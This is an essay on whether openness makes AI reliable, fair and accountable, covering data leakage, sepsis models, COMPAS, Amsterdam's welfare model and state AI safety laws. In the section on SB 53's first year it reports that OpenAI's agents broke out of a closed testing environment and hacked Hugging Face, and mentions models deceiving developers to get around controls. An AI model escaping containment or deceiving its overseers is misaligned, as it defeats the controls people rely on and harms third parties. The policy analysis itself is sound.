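Researchers normally train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. Leakage occurs when flaws in this procedure make the test easier than the real task. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a piece in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, compares leakage to giving away the answers before an exam. The same records may appear in both parts of the data, or the model may use an input that stands in for the outcome. The test cases may also differ from the cases researchers make claims about.

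In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews of published research and counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), gives 294. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's project page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals count papers in which reviewers found errors and are not an estimate of how common leakage is across science. Some individual reviews reported high rates, however, including one in law that found leakage or related faults in 156 of 171 papers.

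Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information from the test cases into training. Another used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

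None of these mistakes was visible in the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by going through the code and data, so a longer description of the results would not have been enough. They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", which requires them to argue step by step that their test is free of leakage. Researchers can still put false statements on the sheet, and others can verify it only if they can rerun the analysis. A company could let an auditor do this without publishing everything.

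Overlap between training data and test questions is harder to check in language models. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, where many test questions and answers appear, and Wan and colleagues found that no company they scored adequately disclosed the overlap. Outsiders can instead write new questions and test the model on them.

### Knowing where a model fails

A model can be reliable for some patients or purposes and not for others, so using it more selectively can improve results without changing the model. Epic recommends disregarding the second sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour in hospital if a complete blood count is not yet available, because the scores varied too much in Epic's own tests. At the four systems in the 2026 study, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that period. A hospital that knows this can run blood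 tests sooner or rely on its staff during the first hour, rather than risk treating a low score as reassuring.

Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the first version of the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. Hospitals with the most sepsis therefore have particular reason to test the model themselves.

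Whether a model is right also depends on its purpose. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the unedited pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to asthmatic patients under the usual care, which includes intensive treatment. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic patient needs to know what would happen without that treatment.

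These studies show that the models have limits and that people can describe them, but not that hospitals used the models differently after learning about those limits. The evidence for this route to reliability is therefore weaker than for the other three.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue against requiring explanations from medical AI. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, so doctors often rely on treatments that they know work but cannot explain. *The Deception of Certainty* recounts London's further point that some treatments based on causal theories turned out to rest on mistakes. Findings from rigorous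 tests therefore deserve more confidence than theories about why something works. If a hospital rejects an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one that it can explain, patients' health may suffer.

The pneumonia case partly supports this argument. The neural network was the more accurate model on past records, but London asks for rigorous testing, which could mean a trial in which doctors used its scores to decide whom to admit. Such a trial might well have exposed the asthma problem, but only after doctors had sent asthmatic patients home. Reading the rules exposed it without putting anyone at risk. However, the repair depended on doctors' beliefs about causes, which London rightly says can be wrong. A doctor who deleted the chest-pain pattern because it looked odd might have removed a real effect from the model.

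Critics also doubt that models are enough like drugs for the comparison to hold. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument that researchers often expect a drug's trial results to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. The spread of results for Epic's first model supports this. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares AI to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because someone has to understand and control the ways they can fail. That is a good reason to train users and tell them a model's limits, but a weaker reason to give them post-hoc explanations, since people in the planted-fault experiments saw explanations and still failed to reject a faulty model.

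London is therefore right that a model need not be explainable before anyone can rely on it. But a test only shows how a model performs under the conditions tested, so prioritizing tested accuracy makes openness about the tests more important. A hospital needs to know which patients the developer included, how the developer defined the illness, which cases were left out and how many false alarms there were.

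A hospital also needs to know what the developer counted as one prediction. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second model had an AUC of 0.90 when they evaluated it once per hospital visit, but 0.76 when they evaluated every score it produced during those visits. Both figures are correct, and a hospital that sees only one of them cannot tell how well the model will work on its wards.

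## Does openness make AI decisions fairer?

An explanation covers a single decision, but unfairness between groups shows up only when someone compares many decisions. Explanations are therefore less able to expose unfair models than many companies and researchers hope.

### One reason for 280 refusals

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, and 700 people in each would repay a loan.

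| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Approved | 630 | 490 |
| Refused | 70 | 210 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 70% |

The lender tells each of the 280 refused applicants that the reason was their postcode. This could be true, because the model might refuse everyone from certain postcodes, where 10% of group A's creditworthy applicants live and 30% of group B's. A counterfactual explanation, that the applicant would have been approved at a different address, would be true as well. But applicants would need the table, not just these explanations, to see that the lender turned down creditworthy people in group B three times as often as those in group A.

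The table is harder to produce than the explanations. The lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many lenders don't record this. It also has to estimate which of the people it refused would have repaid. The groups must be fairly large too. If each group had only 20 creditworthy applicants, the same rates would mean 18 approvals in one and 14 in the other, a gap that could easily be chance. Ferrara warns that audits of small groups, such as young women of one ethnicity, often raise false alarms for this reason, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

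Explanations can help reveal unfair treatment if someone compares them across many applicants. Ferrara describes a method that trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the Shapley values alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the lender's model is treating the groups differently, even if their approval rates are equal. But the method requires explanations and group membership for many applicants, so it is useful to a lender or an auditor rather than to an applicant.

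### Why removing race is not enough

The lender's model in this example never used race, but if group B is an ethnic minority, postcode acted as a proxy for race. A model can learn such a rule without anyone intending it. For example, if banks once refused to lend in minority neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, the old records may make people there look like worse risks than they are.

Deleting the postcode may not help much, because other inputs can carry the same information. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) mentions length of credit history as a proxy for age and university attended as a proxy for gender. Several weak proxies can also add up to a strong one. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites earlier work on models that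 predict occupations from online biographies. The models misclassified women surgeons significantly more often than men surgeons, and such gaps persisted when the models ignored pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Words such as "dance" and "engineering" are highly correlated with a person's gender even though they don't state it.

Ignoring a protected trait can make a model less fair. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports that, within two years, police in Broward County, Florida, rearrested 61% of the men whom COMPAS had rated high risk, but only 48% of the women. A judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

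### Can people correct biased advice?

Even if explanations cannot replace a table of group rates, they might help decision-makers notice bias and overrule it. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers built a model to favour men, predicting repayment for 60% of the men in each set of ten applicants and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. The loan records came from a real lending site but did not include gender, because American law forbids lenders from considering it, so the researchers made up each applicant's gender.

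Charts showing how much each input influenced the model's output helped participants recognise the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used university. But in both cases, people who saw the charts made less fair decisions than those who didn't, mainly because they approved fewer women.

After ten decisions, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. They also told some of those in the university group how strongly each college was associated with women. Without charts, this added information made more people call the model unfair but did not make their decisions fairer. When participants also had charts, disclosure improved both their awareness of the bias and the fairness of their decisions. People seemed to need the group rates, the link between college and gender, and a way to see when that link mattered. The disclosures always came in the second half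 of the experiment, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. An AI's advice was right for eight of them. For the other six, it followed gender stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words linked to gender, such as "husband", with the same advice.

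Neither kind of highlighting changed accuracy significantly: it was 59% without highlights, 57% with job-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted. But the highlights changed who was misclassified. Without them, participants mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19 points to 10, while job-related highlights widened it. People who saw gendered highlights became suspicious and overruled the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* puts the difference between the two groups with highlights at 4.5 percentage points.

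The fairer result therefore came from redistributing errors, not from spotting them. It also depended on the AI's mistakes following a familiar stereotype. If the gendered model had been the more accurate one for women, the same suspicion would have done harm.

A different approach is to show people the model's record on each group as they decide. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people decide on parole for invented prisoners alone, with a simulated AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a simulated chart of the AI's ethnic bias. When people decided alone, the rates at which they wrongly refused parole to Black and white prisoners differed by 40 percentage points on average. The gap was 20 points with only the recommendation and 17 with both the recommendation and the chart.

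This is probably weaker evidence for disclosing group bias than it appears, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. When they decided alone, each saw only two Black and two white prisoners who had not gone on to reoffend, so one mistake changed the error rate for that group by 50 percentage points. A participant with no racial bias who was wrong 40% of the time, about the average in the experiment, would by chance show gaps between the groups of roughly 36, 27 and 19 points in the three conditions. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but this calculation suggests that they account for most of the improvement.

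### Accurate details that mislead

Fairwashing can involve false explanations, like those Slack and Hilgard's team produced by fooling LIME and SHAP, or it can consist entirely of true statements. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate but irrelevant information could make people trust a plainly discriminatory model. Earlier research used the term "trust junk" for material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone judge it.

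The team used records of about 20,000 people who took the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, between 1991 and 1997. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The model did worse because more of the Black men in the records had passed than failed.

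Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus short profiles of similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's grades, family income and other details with everyone else's. The short profiles gave real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The charts implied that the model used the details they showed.

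| | Most detail | Less detail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Share of participants' errors that came from following the model | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (average score) | 34.2 | 26.4 |

The "less detail" column combines the other two groups. Average trust scores rose from 16.8 in the group with the least information to 25.3 in the group with the most. The least-informed group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other two groups each rated it at 4.8. In the least-informed group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

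Each group had only 27 or 28 people. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly between groups, and the difference in racial fairness ratings would not remain significant after a strict correction for asking four such questions. The effects on agreement and trust are better supported. Correll and colleagues also didn't test what happens when people see relevant information. A two-line table would have shown that the model failed 100% of Black men and nobody else, and participants would very likely have noticed.

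Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment suggests another way to fairwash a model without faking its output. Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.5 when they were gendered, although the AI's advice was identical. A company that knew this could choose respectable-looking inputs and keep the same unequal results. An outsider could catch this by comparing decisions and outcomes across groups.

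### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known exposure of a biased model relied on outcomes, not the model's formula. Northpointe kept the calculations behind its COMPAS scores secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores anyway. But ProPublica, an American news organisation, used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. Its reporters matched these to public criminal records and checked who had been arrested again within two years. They counted medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest.

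| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Not arrested again, but rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again, but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. Northpointe argued that a score meant about the same thing for both races, as the last row of the table suggests. This property is called calibration. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) explains that calibration and equal error rates can both hold if the two groups reoffend at the same rate, but these groups did not.

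The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group arrested again, v the share of its medium- and high-risk members arrested again, and m the share of its rearrested members whom the program rated low risk. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

where the false positive rate is the share of people not arrested again who got a medium or high score. For Black defendants this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. Suppose Northpointe had made v and m identical for both groups. The term p / (1 − p) would still differ, and the false positive rate would be about 63% higher for Black defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a more general version of this result and finds that the conditions are compatible only in highly constrained cases.

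*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by showing that a program like COMPAS can give calibrated scores while its separate risk categories have equal error rates. But the formula still applies to the categories, so if their error rates are equal, a "high risk" label must be right more often for the group with more rearrests. A judge who sees only the label therefore faces the original problem. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and disclosure cannot settle that, although it did let the public see that Northpointe had favoured one kind.

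The formula might have helped explain the gap. According to ProPublica, Northpointe said the formula included education and employment but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Without them, nobody outside the company could say how much each question contributed to a score. But even with a full list of weights, people would have had to compare scores with what happened later to learn how often the program was wrong about each group.

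Public data also allowed others to check the journalists' work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that raised the overall rearrest rate in one of their datasets from 36.2% to 45.1%. The figures in the first and last rows of the table are therefore probably too high. The error had little effect on the rates at which COMPAS misclassified people, which were the basis of the accusation.

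Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending, because that is what the records contain. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the records will exaggerate how many of them reoffend. A program could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still be unfair, and neither side's measure would reveal the unfairness.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model intended to choose fairly which welfare applications city staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a wrongful investigation is a real burden. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and used an interpretable model with 15 inputs. The model left out gender, nationality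 and age, and the city tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. When journalists asked for the code, the city released it.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. These results show how much a judgment of the model's fairness depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
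|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with no serious problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had no serious problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the last measure and against everyone else on the other three. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Publishing that choice gave people a chance to dispute it.

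In a trial that had no consequences for applicants, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. This happened even though the model could be read. The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the change made the model less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked.

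In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the original pattern. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with problems. Some of the reversal may be chance, since only a fraction of those applicants were wrongly flagged. The training data was probably also a problem, because past investigators had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that "worth investigating" was open to subjective interpretation. It stopped the pilot that November.

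Measuring error rates by group showed the city that Smart Check was unfair, but openness did not make the system fair. The city made most of these measurements itself, and it might have ended Smart Check even if it had published nothing. Outside access added the finding about parents and a detailed public record of what went wrong. But the journalists had to trust the city, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city ran their tests itself and returned the totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

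The city's published summary was much less informative. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, on a Dutch government website, is titled *Researchworthiness* and says the model treats groups more equally than existing practice does on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city wrote this before the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but does not mention the pilot's results.

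Stopping the model also did not make the process fair. The city's tests had found that caseworkers, who now review the applications again, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam promised a study of human bias but has postponed it several times. Some welfare recipients objected to the model regardless of how its bias compared with the caseworkers'. Their advisory council, which had persuaded the city to drop several inputs, called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

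### What would reveal unfairness

The most useful disclosure from the lender that refused 280 creditworthy people would be its error rates for each group. The lender should include the number of people behind each rate, so that readers can judge whether a gap might be chance. It should also report several measures, so that it can't pick only the most flattering. New York City's bias-audit law requires similar group comparisons for some hiring tools. The lender also needs to update the figures once the model is in use. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A trial without consequences, like Amsterdam's first one, can reveal some of it earlier.

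The lender should also disclose what it trained the model to predict. "Risk" might mean a missed payment, a default or a loan officer's past refusal. If the loan officers were prejudiced, a model that copied their decisions perfectly would repeat their prejudice and still have a reported error rate of zero.

Finally, outsiders need to know which people the data cover. If the lender has approved few people from certain postcodes, it has little evidence about how other applicants from those postcodes would repay, so its error rates for them are mostly guesses.

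## Does openness make AI companies accountable?

Whether openness makes a company accountable depends on who gets the information and what they can make the company do. For example, a lender could publish a table showing that it refuses creditworthy people in one group three times as often as in another, and still do nothing about it.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

Rost borrows the conditions for accountability from Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to answer for its conduct, and the forum can question the actor and impose consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, a professional body or a group of citizens.

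A bank's regulator can demand loan files, ask why the bank tightened its lending cut-off and fine the bank. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask for reasons, but usually needs a court or regulator to penalise the bank. A newspaper can also ask, but the bank can decline to comment.

Consequences need not be punishments. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions work on public services that also lists correcting the error, paying compensation and changing procedures to prevent a repeat. The applicant probably cares more about getting her loan than about a fine. Bovens also thought that accountability helps organisations learn, partly because a public account shows others in similar positions what works. A second bank can't learn from the first one's mistake if the regulator settles the matter in private.

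Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see a system without being able to govern it. If people learn about misconduct and nothing happens, they may become more cynical but no better protected. A company can also publish so much that the important parts are hard to find. Ananny and Crawford wanted critics to examine the people and institutions around a system as well as its code. They also objected that the ideal of transparency assumes people have the time and skill to read disclosures and act on them. This objection is weaker against a report that an official has to read and can act on than against documents addressed to nobody in particular.

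Brännström and colleagues define transparency as answerability, which offers one way to decide who should learn what. On their definition, a system is transparent to someone in a given role if it can answer the questions that role entitles them to ask. A job candidate may ask why the employer rejected her, a recruiter how the recruitment tool produced its scores, and an auditor whether all candidates are treated equally. The tool's vendor and the employer could each document their own part and still leave the candidate's question unanswered.

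The definition deliberately leaves out whether the person can understand the answer. A candidate who gets a complete answer still needs somewhere to take a complaint.

### What a company can reveal about its conduct

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test models for dangerous abilities and respond to any they find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and models acting on their own. They differ in their risk thresholds, how often the company tests, and whether it promises to delete a dangerous model or only to pause work on it.

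Outsiders also need to know whether a company kept the promises in its framework. A record of a release decision could show who approved the model, on what evidence and over whose objections. Incident reports could show what went wrong afterwards. Companies also use models internally, sometimes before releasing them, and the public may know little about what those models do. Employees can see failures that these documents leave out, so some laws protect staff who report them. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) also proposes requiring companies to publish their safety and escalation policies.

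### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to disclose some information to the public and some to the state.

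| What the company discloses | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Within 30 days of any material change, with a justification |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
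| Critical safety incidents | The same office, exempt from public-records requests | Within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the internal use of models. The company chooses its own thresholds, but the law then requires it to follow the framework. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

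Companies may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require anyone to check whether the redactions were necessary.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to these penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, removed contractors from the staff protections and took risk assessments of internal use out of public view, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

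The protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees are protected when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they tell a journalist. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

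*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law's general approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices while the state collects evidence for later laws. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report partly agrees and calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

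### The law's first year

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment. Its agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California said that the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definitions make that conclusion plausible. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack can therefore be a serious warning without meeting the definition.

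OpenAI's public account still had an effect. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September after the attack and later subpoenaed the company. Bonta's office can now demand answers, as Bovens requires of a forum, although a subpoena is not a penalty. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law. In December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model.

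A second dispute began when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared documents OpenAI had published. In May OpenAI released the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group found no tiers in the documents for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complies. The company had rated the models under an older internal framework that does not assess loss of control.

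OpenAI's framework ties its promised safeguards to tiers, so readers cannot tell which ones apply from the alignment and monitoring results in the system card for Astra. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had published both the promise and the card. The group cannot bring a case under SB 53 itself, so any penalty depends on the Attorney General.

Companies can also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 changes to what a commitment required. In their accounts, the developers clearly identified 140 of these changes, named only the general area of another 134, and left out the remaining 118. Readers could not properly identify the last two groups, 64% of the changes, from the accounts alone.

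Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold by whether a model doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the figures and dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Of the existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so weakenings made up about half of all changes. Accounts of the changes failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

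SB 53 does not seem to have made these accounts clearer. The share of poorly identified changes was 60% in the three revisions before it took effect and 67% in the five after, but eight revisions are too few to measure its effect. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes, and language models did the rest of the coding, so no second person has independently checked the judgements. It is clearer that the law doesn't require everything a reader needs. It requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed, but not a list of the changes. A marked-up copy would show them, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

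The confidential filings are harder to assess. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, and SB 53 requires no public summary of the reports on internal use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports the office received or what it did about them.

### Telling officials instead of the public

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one had occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator would assess the developers and publish annual reports. Fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.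 The Act takes effect in January 2027, so how companies will respond is not yet known. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

National rules have also been proposed. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The following month Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The underlying worry, according to the Carnegie report, is that AI could fully automate AI research and make capabilities increase very rapidly.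 A rule that applies only when a company releases a product could miss much of that process. SB 53 does require companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but only officials see the summaries.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that, under voluntary promises and recent laws, companies increasingly share information privately with officials. It reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but not about how often harms and serious incidents occur. The review found that the leading organisations had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, while the others had made limited progress. Companies report child sexual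 abuse material, for example, but the public does not know how common most other misuse is.

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release. Without the document, the public could not compare a company's conduct with what it had agreed to do.

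Private reporting lets a company describe an unfixed security flaw to officials without telling hackers about it, and the company may be more candid if its rivals won't read the report. But secrecy makes it difficult to hold the officials to account. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but doesn't give it the power to order a company to change anything. If the office ignored a series of similar incidents, the public might have no way to know. Annual totals that don't name companies would help people see trends, but wouldn't show which company had a problem or whether the company fixed it.

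### How far to trust a company's own account

Developers write most of these documents about themselves. The documents can still be accurate, and companies sometimes publish very damaging facts, as OpenAI did when it disclosed an attack by its own agents. Outsiders can be more confident in claims they can test, such as Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis models, than in claims they usually cannot test, such as a statement that managers took safety concerns seriously before a release.

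Employees can sometimes fill this gap. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

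Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because Robinson knew how OpenAI produced the documents that outsiders rely on. Robinson also gave up a job, which makes the criticism more persuasive than an anonymous complaint. But the claim that OpenAI's culture is broken is a general judgement, and it does not identify a false figure in a system card or a test that the company skipped. Staff who leave may also be unusually worried or unhappy, while satisfied staff have less reason to speak publicly. OpenAI's reply is equally general, so neither statement lets a reader work out whether a particular report is accurate.

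Dated records of release decisions would help more. If a safety team recommended a delay and managers overruled it, a regulator could compare the team's memo with the published report and ask the managers why. An employee who knew about the memo could tell the regulator where to look. Staff protections are probably most useful for this, because investigators can then find the evidence, and the public doesn't have to choose between an employee's word and a company's.

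### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required disclosure from employers for longer than California has from AI developers. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that scores job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool needs an independent bias audit every year, and has to publish a summary and notify candidates in the city. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group:

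impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum and relies on publication to put pressure on employers.

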